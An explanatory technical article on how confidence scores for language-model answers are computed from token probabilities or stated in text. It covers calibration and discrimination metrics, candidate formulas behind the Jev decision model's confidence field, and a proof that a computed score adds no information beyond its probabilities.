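# Confidence computed from token probabilities and verbalised confidence in language models

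## Token probabilities and the two things called confidence

A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Developers who use these models through APIs, interfaces that other programs can call, often want a "confidence" number with each answer. Software can calculate a computed confidence by applying a fixed formula to the probabilities the model gave to its possible outputs, or the model can write a verbalised confidence in its text when asked how sure it is. Both tend to appear as percentages, so they are easy to confuse.

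Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia. The model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.92 and answers with it. When the person asks how sure it is, the model writes "I am 95% sure". The two figures come from different steps of the process, though they are close and both look like a degree of certainty about Canberra.

### From scores to a token

Models read and write tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of one. A model's vocabulary typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them, according to Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run. At each step the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

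$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is a setting called the temperature, which we can take to be 1 for now. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the total makes the values add up to 1.

Take a toy vocabulary of four tokens, "Canberra", "Sydney", "Melbourne" and "Perth", with scores 5.21, 2.48, 1.10 and 0. Their exponentials are about 183.1, 11.9, 3.0 and 1.0, which sum to roughly 199. Dividing by that sum gives 0.92, 0.06, 0.015 and 0.005. These four numbers are the output distribution. (A real model may need several tokens for "Canberra", and the probability of the word is then the product of theirs.)

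The model still has to produce one token, usually by sampling. As Hydari and Iqbal describe it, the software lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, draws a pseudo-random number and takes the token whose segment contains that number. A number below 0.92 gives "Canberra", and one from 0.92 up to 0.98 gives "Sydney". About eight runs in a hundred would therefore name the wrong city. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token instead. Either way, the software adds the chosen token to the model's input, and the model computes a new distribution for the next token.

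Temperature changes the token distribution before sampling. A value below 1 widens the differences between scores, which makes the most likely token more probable, and a value above 1 narrows them.

| Token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.995 | 0.920 | 0.686 |
| Sydney | 0.004 | 0.060 | 0.175 |
| Melbourne | 0.000 | 0.015 | 0.088 |
| Perth | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.051 |

Changing the temperature never changes the order of the options. These columns can also be worked out without the raw scores, because Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling gives the same result. As the temperature approaches zero, all the probability moves to the top token, and at very high temperatures it spreads evenly. The user picks the temperature. OpenAI's API, for example, accepts anything from 0 to 2,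 according to the reference page *Create chat completion*. "The probability of Canberra" is therefore incomplete without a temperature, and the figure of 0.92 is for temperature 1.

APIs mostly return the natural logarithms of probabilities, called log probabilities or logprobs. The logprob for Canberra is $\ln 0.92 = -0.083$, which converts back to a probability as $e^{-0.083} = 0.92$. Because a probability is at most 1, its logprob is at most 0, and values nearer 0 mean more probable tokens. In a typical example from *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, a guide to Google's API by Dong (2025), a model labels a lukewarm sentence about a restaurant "Neutral" with a logprob of −0.0214, or a probability of about 98%.

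A returned logprob may not describe the distribution the software sampled from. According to the guide *Differences from V0*, vLLM, an open-source program for running models, by default returns logprobs from before temperature is applied, but has a setting to return the later values instead. At temperature 0.5, a server with the default setting would report 0.92 for a token it chose 99.5% of the time.

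### Where 0.92 and "95%" come from

The 0.92 is a property of the distribution and is set before the draw, so it would have been the same if the draw had landed on "Sydney". Sending the same request to the same model gives the same value, apart from small numerical differences caused by how the servers run.

The model produced the "95%" later and in a different way. By then its input contained the question, the answer "Canberra" and the follow-up question. The model computed a distribution for the first token of its reply, the software picked "I", and these two steps repeated until the next token had to be a number. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, trace such a reply token by token: the model computes a distribution from which "99" is drawn, then another from which "%" is drawn. *ConfTuner* (2025), which describes a method for training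 models to state their confidence, makes the same step explicit by applying a softmax to the scores of the tokens 0 to 100.

Suppose that at this point "95" had probability 0.40, "90" had 0.30, "99" had 0.20 and "100" had 0.10. Then six runs in ten would have produced a different figure for the same answer. There are now three numbers: 0.92 for "Canberra", 0.40 for the token "95", and the 95% stated in the reply. Nothing in the softmax formula ties the stated figure to either of the others. Training might bring them into line, but whether it does has to be measured. Greedy decoding would make the reply repeatable, but the stated figure would still be generated text. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) lists a probability printed as text as "a separate observable channel" from next-token probabilities.

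The two figures also depend on different inputs. The model computed 0.92 before the answer was part of its text. The stated figure can depend on any text that precedes it, and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) expresses it as a probability conditional on the question, the reasoning and the answer. A model that has to state its confidence before it reasons has less information to use, and *CALIBER* (2026) treats the position of the statement as part of its definition.

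### What "how confident is it?" can mean

The model's confidence in "Canberra" can mean the probability that it produces that text, which the output distribution gives exactly as 0.92. Token probabilities are the only confidence signal that exists by construction, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*; any other requires prompting the model or interpreting its behaviour. Keeling and Street object that these probabilities are assigned to tokens, whereas confidence is in a proposition. A model that splits its probability between "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" gives neither wording a high probability, even if it would never name another city.

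More often the person wants to know how likely the answer is to be right. A single answer, such as that Canberra is the capital, is either right or wrong, so the useful measure is the fraction of answers with a given score that are right. OpenAI's recipe for developers, *Using logprobs* (2023), illustrates the difference between a token probability and the likelihood of being right. A model had to judge whether an article about Ada Lovelace held enough information to answer certain questions. On two questions that the article only partly covered, it answered "False" to one with probability 99.14% and "True" to the other with 99.59%. OpenAI comments that confidence here measures certainty in the classification, "not whether the classification is correct".

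Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, separate the two meanings of confidence using a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model that imitates human writing will give "heads" the same share that people give it when they write about coins. A model that aims to predict the next toss correctly should put all its probability on "heads", because that guess wins most often. Neither objective requires an output of 0.6, so a different number doesn't mean the model is malfunctioning.

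The remaining meaning of confidence is the figure the model states about itself, which is 95%. Wagner and Abend argue that asking for a probability in the text is, in theory, the sounder way to get the chance of an event. Their argument concerns what the number is supposed to refer to and leaves open whether it is accurate. Keeling and Street question whether models have degrees of belief to report, and find the evidence inconclusive. A developer can test the figure without settling that question by comparing it, like any other score, with a record of which answers were right.

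### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination both matter when testing a confidence score. A score is calibrated if answers given confidence $x$ are right a fraction $x$ of the time. A score discriminates if it ranks right answers above wrong ones.

Mattei and Loureiro distinguish calibration in predicting the next token from calibration in answering questions. A language model's probabilities for a coin flip can match how often people write "heads" and still be wrong about how often the coin lands heads. Only calibration in answering questions would justify reading a score of 0.92 as a 92% chance that the answer is right.

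The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ answers into groups with similar confidence and averages the gap between each group's accuracy and its mean confidence, weighted by the group's size $n_m$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) defines it as the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher score, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

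The table below shows ten invented answers, seven of them right, with three invented scores. The ECE row is calculated by grouping answers with the same score.

| Capital of | Answer | Right? | Flat score | Inflated score | Graded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Canberra | yes | 0.70 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Canada | Ottawa | yes | 0.70 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Egypt | Cairo | yes | 0.70 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
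| Japan | Tokyo | yes | 0.70 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Kenya | Nairobi | yes | 0.70 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Brazil | Brasília | yes | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| New Zealand | Wellington | yes | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| Kazakhstan | Almaty | no | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Nigeria | Lagos | no | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Turkey | Istanbul | no | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| **ECE** | | | 0 | 0.29 | 0 |
| **AUROC** | | | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

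The flat score is perfectly calibrated, since it is always 0.70 and seven answers in ten are right. But it can't help find the mistakes, because it ties all 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The inflated score ranks every pair correctly, yet it assigns 95% to three answers that are all wrong. The graded score also has no calibration error, and it ranks 15 pairs correctly and ties 6, which gives 18/21 when each tie counts as half.

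ECE depends somewhat on the grouping. With ten equal-width groups, 0.95 and 0.99 fall in the same group, and the inflated score's ECE drops from 0.292 to 0.278.

The inflated score is much easier to fix than the flat one. Anyone with enough marked answers can learn to read 0.99 as "right" and 0.95 as "wrong", but relabelling can't separate right answers from wrong ones if they all have the same score. Rescaling scores without changing their order leaves AUROC unchanged, so AUROC is a fairer comparison than ECE when only one of two scores has been rescaled this way. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.16–0.27 for verbalised confidence from four models and 0.03–0.11 for confidence based on token probabilities, but the researchers had first adjusted the token-based score to match observed accuracy. The AUROC was 0.53–0.60 for verbalised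 confidence and 0.63–0.75 for the token-based score, which is better evidence that the token-based score held more information about which answers were right.

The adjustment was a change of temperature, which preserves the order of options within a question but can reorder confidence between questions when there are more than two options. Suppose one question has options with probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another has one option at 0.48 and four others at 0.13 each. At temperature 1, the first question has the higher top probability. At temperature 0.5, the top probabilities become 0.51 and 0.77, so the second question has the higher one.

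Scores like those in the flat column occur in practice. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested models of up to 7 billion parameters on factual and mathematical questions. On 842 questions, they compared verbalised confidence with agreement among ten sampled answers. Verbalised confidence had the lower ECE (0.037 against 0.070) but only half the resolution, a measure of how far accuracy differs between groups of answers with different scores. They attribute this to verbalised confidence clustering, after calibration, near the models' overall accuracy of 28%.

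Training can also improve calibration without improving discrimination. Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward that penalised the squared gap between its stated confidence and whether it was right. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise. The model had mostly shifted among a few high confidence values that it used often, which brought its average confidence closer to its accuracy.

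## How a confidence score is computed from the probabilities

Several formulas are used to compute confidence, and they can give quite different numbers for the same answer. Jev, a model that TypeSafe AI of San Francisco launched in September 2026, is a convenient test case because it returns both a confidence score and the probabilities.

Jev is a model that returns probabilities over answers the developer has listed, and it writes no text. TypeSafe calls it a "System One model", but Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, prefers "decision model". The developer sends a "state", such as a customer's message, with one or more questions about it. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* describes three types of question, and Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) gives the limits on their size.

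| Question type | What the developer supplies | What Jev returns |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Up to 255 options | The chosen option, a probability for each option, and `confidence` |
| Score | 2 to 10 ordered levels, described in words | A position on the scale, a probability for each level, and `confidence` |
| Noul (from "Bernoulli") | A yes/no question | The probability of yes |

Copes (2026), in *A deep dive into Jev, TypeSafe's System One model*, shows that the response is structured data with one entry per question. Each entry contains the probabilities and a separate `confidence` field, which is a number from 0 to 1. Jev evaluates each question in isolation, so the field applies to one answer rather than to the whole request.

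TypeSafe has not published Jev's design. Hume (2026), in *Jev’s Architecture Unmasked*, tried to infer it from 10,000 API calls by checking how response times changed with input length and whether the order of the questions mattered. Hume's best guess is that Jev processes its input much as a language model does, and that a small trained function then converts the model's internal state directly into one probability per option, without sampling or writing a number out as text. Confidence is calculated after the probabilities in this account, which Hume calls speculative, under the heading "Train the distribution, then calculate confidence".

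An ordinary language model can produce a similar list. *NOT JEV*, an independent project that runs small models in a web browser, takes the model's scores for the tokens that stand for the listed options and applies softmax to those alone. This discards the probability the model gave to all other tokens. If a developer lists only Sydney and Melbourne in the Canberra example, the two cities get 0.80 and 0.20, although the model gave them just 0.06 and 0.015. *NOT JEV* warns that its figures are "not calibrated confidence" for reasons like this. Jevals advises adding an "other" option to Jev's questions because the probabilities always sum to 1.

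### Formulas for a choice among listed answers

TypeSafe's quick-start example is a message from a customer who has been unable to connect a Stripe payment account for three days. One question is which team should handle it. According to *Jev 図解ガイド*, an unofficial Japanese guide that reproduces the response, Jev gave "technical" 0.840, "billing" 0.159 and "sales" 0.001, with a confidence of 0.596.

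The simplest score is the top probability, here 0.840. The Python library cappr takes this approach. Its *Why predict probabilities?* describes the probabilities of the listed answers as "indicating confidence" and suggests sending an answer to a person if its probability is too low. Another simple score is the margin, the top probability minus the second-highest, which is 0 when two options tie for first.

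With three options, the top probability can never fall below a third. The rescaled top probability corrects for this, so that an even spread over $K$ options gives 0 and certainty gives 1:

$$\frac{p_{\text{top}} - 1/K}{1 - 1/K}$$

These three scores ignore how the remaining probability is divided, apart from the margin's use of the runner-up. Entropy uses the whole distribution. Each option contributes $-p \ln p$, and the total is largest, at $\ln K$, when all options are equally likely. Dividing by that maximum gives normalised entropy, and subtracting the result from 1 makes high values mean certainty:

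$$1 - \frac{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}{\ln K}$$

For the Stripe message, the three contributions are 0.1465, 0.2924 and 0.0069, which add up to about 0.446. The maximum for three options is $\ln 3 = 1.099$, so the score is $1 - 0.446/1.099 = 0.594$. Billing contributes twice as much uncertainty as technical, even though it is much less probable.

Squaring the probabilities also uses the whole distribution. The sum of the squares is the chance that two independent draws would pick the same option, and it can be rescaled in the same way as the top probability:

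$$\frac{\sum_i p_i^2 - 1/K}{1 - 1/K}$$

| Formula | Score for (0.840, 0.159, 0.001) |
|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.840 |
| Rescaled top probability | 0.760 |
| Margin | 0.681 |
| Rescaled sum of squares | 0.596 |
| One minus normalised entropy | 0.594 |
| **Jev's reported confidence** | **0.596** |

TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* says developers can use confidence to decide whether and how to act on an answer, but gives no formula. The numbers above rule out the first three formulas, because rounding can change those scores by only about 0.001, too little to explain the difference from the reported confidence. This is an inference, and a definition from TypeSafe would override it.

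The entropy formula is still possible once rounding is taken into account. The true probabilities could be 0.8402, 0.1590 and 0.0008, which round to the published figures and give 0.596. Across all the values that round to those figures, the entropy score runs from about 0.591 to 0.597. The sum of squares fits slightly better because it gives 0.596 directly from the published figures, but one response isn't enough to tell which formula is used, and some other formula could also fit. Still, a match this close is unlikely to be an accident, and it suggests that TypeSafe computes confidence from the probabilities in the same response. If so, a developer could compute it from them too.

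A near-tie would separate the two candidates. Jevals recorded one when it asked Jev how to respond to a coding agent, a program that writes and runs code, which was about to overwrite the main copy of a project's code while fixing a login test. Jev gave "ask" 0.50 and "block" 0.49, which leaves about 0.01 for "run". The entropy score is about 0.32 and the sum-of-squares score about 0.24, a larger difference than rounding could produce. The margin is only 0.01 because "ask" and "block" were almost equally likely, while the other two scores are higher because they also reflect the low probability of "run".

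### Reading the number

If Jev's probabilities are calibrated, "technical" has an 84% chance of being right, even though its confidence score is only 0.596. Any three-option answer with that score has a top probability between 0.84 and 0.88 if the formula uses entropy, and between 0.84 and 0.85 if it uses the sum of squares. With either formula, the share of such answers that are right can't match both the top probability and the confidence score.

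TypeSafe says that Jev's answers come with "calibrated probabilities and confidence scores" (quoted in Molas, 2026, *Jev can't be calibrated*). Calibration in the usual sense could apply to the probabilities but not to this confidence score. Molas doubts that even the probabilities are calibrated. Jev returns the same numbers for the same input whoever sends it, but two companies can receive very different mixes of messages, so probabilities that are calibrated for one may be miscalibrated for the other.

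Correcting the probabilities also changes the confidence. Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, found that answers Jev scored between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44% of the time. Fitting a single temperature to 50 labelled messages cut the calibration error by a third. If a developer similarly corrects the quick-start response with a temperature of 2, the probabilities become 0.680, 0.296 and 0.023, and the entropy score drops from 0.59 to 0.35. The `confidence` field in Jev's response would still be based on the uncorrected probabilities, so the developer would need to compute a new score.

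### Score and yes/no questions

For a score question, Jev returns the expected level, which is the sum of each level's number multiplied by its probability. In an example from Jevals, Jev rated a restaurant review on a scale from 0 (negative) to 3 (glowing). It gave "mixed" (level 1) a probability of 0.69 and "positive" (level 2) a probability of 0.31, so the score was $1 \times 0.69 + 2 \times 0.31 = 1.31$.

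A score's confidence is separate from how high the score is. The quick-start response gives the customer's frustration a score of 1.035 on a scale from 0 (calm) to 2 (furious), with a confidence of 0.842. If Jev uses the same formula for scores as for choices, this confidence means that most of the probability is on one level, and the confidence would be just as high for a customer who was clearly calm.

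These two numbers are also compatible with both candidate formulas. A score of 1.035 on three levels means that level 2 is more probable than level 0 by 0.035. The entropy formula then gives a confidence of 0.842 if the probabilities of levels 0, 1 and 2 are about 0.002, 0.961 and 0.037. The sum of squares gives the same confidence if they are about 0.010, 0.945 and 0.045. Both sets are plausible, and the level probabilities in the full response would show which formula is right.

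Both formulas ignore the order of the levels. Suppose Jev splits its probability evenly between "calm" and the middle level for one customer, and evenly between "calm" and "furious" for another. The entropy score is 0.37 for both. But the first customer's frustration score is 0.5, which falls between the two levels Jev gave probability to, while the second's is 1.0, the middle level, to which Jev gave none. A developer can detect the second case by calculating the standard deviation of the levels, weighted by their probabilities, which is 0.5 for the first customer and 1 for the second.

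Noul questions have no confidence field, but confidence can be computed from the returned probability alone. A low probability means a confident "no". When Jevals asked whether the writer of a support ticket wanted a refund, Jev returned 0.07, which means "no" with probability 0.93.

With only two possible answers, the choice of formula hardly matters. If the more likely answer has probability 0.90, the margin is 0.80, the rescaled sum of squares is 0.64 and the entropy score is 0.53. All three scores rise with the top probability, so they rank answers in the same order, and a developer who switches formulas only has to adjust the threshold.

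### How the formula changes which answers pass

With three or more options, the formulas can disagree about which of two answers deserves more confidence, as when one question has probabilities (0.6, 0.4, 0) and another has (0.7, 0.15, 0.15).

| Formula | (0.6, 0.4, 0) | (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Rescaled top probability | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Margin | 0.20 | 0.55 |
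| Rescaled sum of squares | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| One minus normalised entropy | 0.39 | 0.25 |

Suppose software acts on any answer with a confidence of at least 0.3 and sends the rest to a person. With the entropy score, it acts on the first answer and sends the second to a person, even though the second has the higher top probability. With the sum of squares, it acts on the second answer (whose unrounded score is 0.3025) and sends the first to a person. The two formulas therefore lead to different decisions, although for practical purposes they fit Jev's quick-start response equally well.

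If the probabilities are calibrated and all mistakes are equally bad, the top probability is the right score for deciding whether to act on an answer, because it is the chance that the answer is right. Using entropy would mean acting on an answer with a 40% chance of being wrong while holding back one with a 30% chance. Entropy makes more sense if the next step is to narrow down the possibilities. In the first question only two options remain, so one well-chosen follow-up question could settle it.

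The probabilities a model produces are often miscalibrated, which can erase the theoretical advantage of the top probability. In speech recognition, NVIDIA's *Entropy-Based Methods for Word-Level ASR Confidence Estimation* reports that entropy-based scores can be four times better than the top probability at detecting wrong words. These scores use variants of entropy with an adjustable setting that compensates for overconfidence, much as temperature does. The result may not carry over to a choice among three support teams, but it shows that the best formula has to be found by testing.

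The number of options also affects the score. In the table below, the model always splits its probability 60/40 between the same two options, and the developer adds more options that get zero probability.

| Options listed | Top probability | Margin | Rescaled sum of squares | One minus normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
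| 255 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.88 |

The entropy score rises from almost zero to 0.88 because of the $\ln K$ in the formula, although the relative probabilities of the two options haven't changed. A 60/40 split is close to an even spread over two options but far from an even spread over 255. A real model would give the extra options a little probability, but with 1% spread over the other 253, the score would still be 0.86.

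This makes fixed thresholds risky. *Jev 図解ガイド* describes a design in which software answers a balance enquiry at a confidence of 0.6 but asks for confirmation before a money transfer unless confidence is above 0.85. If Jev's score is based on entropy, a 60/40 split could pass the 0.85 threshold when the list of options is long enough, while the quick-start answer, with a top probability of 84%, would narrowly miss the 0.6 threshold. A threshold chosen for one question should be tested again whenever the number of options changes.

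### Formulas for free text

A confidence score for a written answer has to combine the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Suppose an answer has three tokens, with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5.

Multiplying the three token probabilities gives $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.36$. At temperature 1, this is the probability that the model writes exactly these three tokens. Software usually adds the logprobs and converts the total back to a probability, which gives the same result: $e^{-0.105 - 0.223 - 0.693} = 0.36$. For fields that a model fills in, the software library GEPA converts each field's joint logprob to a probability and uses that as confidence.

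The product shrinks as an answer gets longer. A hundred tokens with a probability of 0.95 each have a product of about 0.006. Spotify's *Building Confidence* (2024) describes averaging the logprobs instead of adding them, to correct for length. In the three-token example, the mean logprob is −0.341. Converting it back gives $e^{-0.341} = 0.71$, which is the geometric mean of the three probabilities. The mean logprob and the geometric mean rank answers in the same order, so the choice between them only affects presentation. The value 0.71 is the probability each token would need, if all three were equal, for the product to be 0.36, and it is not the probability of any event.

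A third approach takes the lowest token probability, here 0.5. This suits answers such as account numbers, where one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. NVIDIA found that taking the minimum of the scores within a word lowers the confidence of incorrect words more than taking the mean or the product.

These formulas can also rank answers differently:

| Token probabilities | Product | Geometric mean | Lowest token |
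|---|---|---|---|
| Two tokens at 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Eight tokens at 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Seven tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.40 |

The product ranks the two-token answer first because it is short. The geometric mean ranks it last, below an answer containing a token with a probability of only 0.4. The lowest-token score ranks the answer containing that token last, but would give it the same score of 0.40 if all eight of its tokens had a probability of 0.4.

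The three formulas don't distinguish doubt about the answer from doubt about its wording, so the 0.4 could reflect uncertainty about which city is the capital or only about how to phrase the answer. A developer who knows which tokens contain the answer can score only those, as GEPA does when it scores a single field.

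## Why the computed score adds no information

Snowflake, a company that runs databases in the cloud, offers a decision model that takes the same three types of question as Jev. An example in Snowflake's *Cortex AI Functions* asks the model what kind of document a text is. The model gives "invoice" a probability of 0.9964, "receipt" 0.0023 and "contract" 0.0013, and the response also contains a confidence of 0.9761. One minus the normalised entropy of the unrounded probabilities matches that confidence to ten decimal places, while the rescaled sum of squares would give 0.989. (Requests to Snowflake's model have much the same layout as requests to Jev. This makes entropy the likelier formula for Jev too, but doesn't settle the matter.)

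A developer who receives this response has four numbers, and could have worked out the confidence from the other three. The confidence therefore can't improve any prediction the developer makes about the document. The same argument covers every computed confidence. Call the score $C$, the probabilities that go into it $P$, and the outcome someone wants to predict $Y$, for example whether the answer is right. The argument has three premises:

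1. $C$ is a fixed function of $P$, so the same probabilities always give the same score.
2. The reader of the score also has $P$.
3. Information about $Y$ means whatever changes the best possible prediction of $Y$.

If all three hold, $C$ gives the reader no information about $Y$. The proof below makes this precise and shows how much information a score can lose.

### The proof

The proof uses entropy, this time with logarithms to base 2, so that the unit is the bit. The entropy of $Y$, written $H(Y)$, measures how uncertain $Y$ is. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that happens 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits. Three related quantities build on it:

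- The conditional entropy $H(Y \mid P)$ is the average uncertainty about $Y$ that remains for someone who has $P$.
- The mutual information $I(Y;P) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid P)$ is the amount by which $P$ reduces the uncertainty.
- The conditional mutual information $I(Y;C \mid P)$ is the further reduction that $C$ brings to someone who already has $P$.

The claim to prove is that $I(Y;C \mid P) = 0$. For any given $P$, the score can take only one value, so no uncertainty about it remains and $H(C \mid P) = 0$. Conditional mutual information is symmetric, which means that it also equals the amount by which $Y$ reduces the uncertainty about $C$:

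$$I(Y;C \mid P) = H(C \mid P) - H(C \mid P, Y)$$

The first term on the right is zero. The second is also zero, because entropy can't be negative and learning $Y$ can't increase the average uncertainty about $C$. Therefore $I(Y;C \mid P) = 0$, which means the probability of $Y$ given both $P$ and $C$ equals its probability given $P$ alone.

The chain rule for mutual information then shows how $C$ compares with $P$. It allows the information in the pair to be counted in either order:

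$$I(Y;P) + I(Y;C \mid P) = I(Y;C) + I(Y;P \mid C)$$

Since $I(Y;C \mid P)$ is zero, rearranging gives

$$I(Y;C) = I(Y;P) - I(Y;P \mid C) \le I(Y;P)$$

By the data processing inequality, a score contains at most as much information about the outcome as the probabilities it was computed from. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2025) states the inequality for any chain in which the processed data depend on the outcome only through the original data. The processing can include random steps, as long as the randomness is independent of the outcome. If such noise were added to a confidence score, the score could no longer be predicted exactly from $P$, but it still wouldn't contain any new information about the outcome.

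The proof doesn't require the model to be calibrated. Even if the probabilities are badly wrong, the score adds no information to them. The proof also holds for any outcome $Y$, such as whether the answer is right, which answer is right, or whether the customer later complains.

A version of the argument about decisions needs no information theory. Suppose a developer has a rule $d(P, C)$ that uses both the probabilities and the score to choose an action. Since $C = f(P)$ for some formula $f$, the rule

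$$d'(P) = d(P, f(P))$$

chooses the same action for every input and uses only the probabilities. It makes the same mistakes at the same cost, whatever the costs are. The reverse isn't true, because a rule that uses only $C$ can't always copy one that uses $P$. For outcomes with two possible values, Turgeman and Tirer prove that the best classifier working from processed data makes at least as many errors on average as the best one working from the original data.

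### What a score can lose

Keeping only the score $C$ loses $I(Y;P \mid C)$, the information about $Y$ that the probabilities $P$ would add to $C$. Only when this is zero does $C$ contain as much information about $Y$ as $P$ does. Statisticians then call $C$ sufficient for $Y$.

If a model is calibrated strongly enough that answers with the same full set of probabilities are right as often as their top probability indicates, the other probabilities add no information beyond the top probability about whether an answer is right. They still matter for other questions, such as which option is right if the model's choice is wrong.

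When there are three or more options, entropy can lose information about whether the chosen answer is right. A model that gives three options probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has an entropy score of 0.37, and so does one that gives them 0.773, 0.1135 and 0.1135. If the probabilities are calibrated, the chosen answer is right 50% of the time in the first case and 77% of the time in the second. If each case occurred half the time, the probabilities would contain 0.059 bits of information about whether the answer is right, but the entropy score would contain none because it is the same in both cases.

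*AISA* (2026), which describes a safety assistant for highway construction, prefers entropy to the top probability, which is "blind to the shape of the rest" of the distribution. The system uses entropy to rate how well a written account lets the software fill in a record. For that purpose, it may help to know whether the remaining probability is on one alternative or spread over many. *AISA* adds that low entropy shows only that "the model has committed", so the model could still be wrong.

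In practice, probabilities are rarely calibrated well enough for the top probability to be exactly sufficient. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, compared scores for image classifiers on four sets of pictures. Averaged over all four, the top probability had an AUROC of 0.876 for separating right from wrong predictions, and entropy had 0.870. On retinal scans, where the classifiers were much less well calibrated than on the others, entropy was slightly ahead, 0.782 to 0.778. Differences this small give little reason to prefer either score. Both are computed from the same probabilities, so anyone who has those can use whichever works better.

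### A worked example in bits

Suppose a calibrated model judges whether statements are true. Its probability $p$ of "yes" is 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.1, each for a quarter of the statements, and it answers "yes" if $p$ is above one half. The confidence score is the absolute difference between the probabilities of the two answers, $C = |2p - 1|$.

| Probability of "yes" | Model's answer | Confidence $C$ | Chance the answer is right | Chance the statement is true |
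|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | yes | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | yes | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | no | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | no | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Overall, 75% of answers are right, so the uncertainty about whether an answer is right is 0.811 bits. Given the probability, the chance of a right answer is either 0.9, with an entropy of 0.469 bits, or 0.6, with an entropy of 0.971 bits. These entropies average 0.720 bits, so the probability contains $0.811 - 0.720 = 0.091$ bits of information about whether the answer is right. The confidence score contains exactly the same amount and is sufficient for this question, because a score of 0.8 always means a 90% chance of being right and a score of 0.2 always means 60%.

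Half of the statements are true, so the uncertainty about whether a statement is true starts at 1 bit. The probability reduces it to the same average of 0.720 bits, so it provides 0.280 bits of information. The confidence score provides none, because half of the statements with a score of 0.8 have a 90% chance of being true and half have a 10% chance, which leaves the overall chance at 50%. The overall chance is also 50% for statements with a score of 0.2.

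The table below adds a reader who has only the model's answer.

| What the reader has | Bits about whether the answer is right | Bits about whether the statement is true |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 0.091 | 0 |
| Answer only | 0 | 0.189 |
| Answer and confidence | 0.091 | 0.280 |
| Probability | 0.091 | 0.280 |
| Probability and confidence | 0.091 | 0.280 |

For someone who has only the answer, the confidence score raises the information about the statement from 0.189 to 0.280 bits, because with two options the answer and the score together determine the probability. The score adds nothing in either column for someone who already has the probability.

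Even a calibrated model's probabilities add little information. A probability of 0.9 is only 15 points above the overall accuracy of 75%, and half of the statements get a probability close to 50%.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A confidence and a probability can be the same piece of evidence even when the numbers differ, so a high confidence next to a high probability in a response is not necessarily a second opinion. The two values are still "not interchangeable", as Snowflake warns, because a threshold that suits one won't generally suit the other.

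The worked example shows how much treating the computed score as separate evidence can inflate an estimate. Before seeing any score, the odds that an answer is right are 3 to 1. The model's top probability is 0.9 for 60% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, so seeing 0.9 multiplies the odds by 3, giving the correct odds of 9 to 1, or 90%. A computed confidence of 0.8 also multiplies the odds by 3 when it is the only evidence. Someone who counted both scores would get odds of 27 to 1, or a 96% chance that the answer is right. They would expect about one mistake in 28 such answers, but the actual rate is one in 10.

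Double counting also exaggerates doubt. A top probability of 0.6 halves the odds that the answer is right from 3 to 1.5, which correctly gives a 60% chance. Halving them again for the confidence of 0.2 gives odds of 0.75, or a 43% chance. The person would then believe the answer is more likely wrong than right, and might reverse answers that are right 60% of the time.

The same error can occur in a rule that requires both numbers to be high. Suppose software acts on a yes/no answer only if the top probability is at least 0.8 and the margin is at least 0.6. The margin reaches 0.6 exactly when the top probability reaches 0.8, so the second condition never changes a decision.

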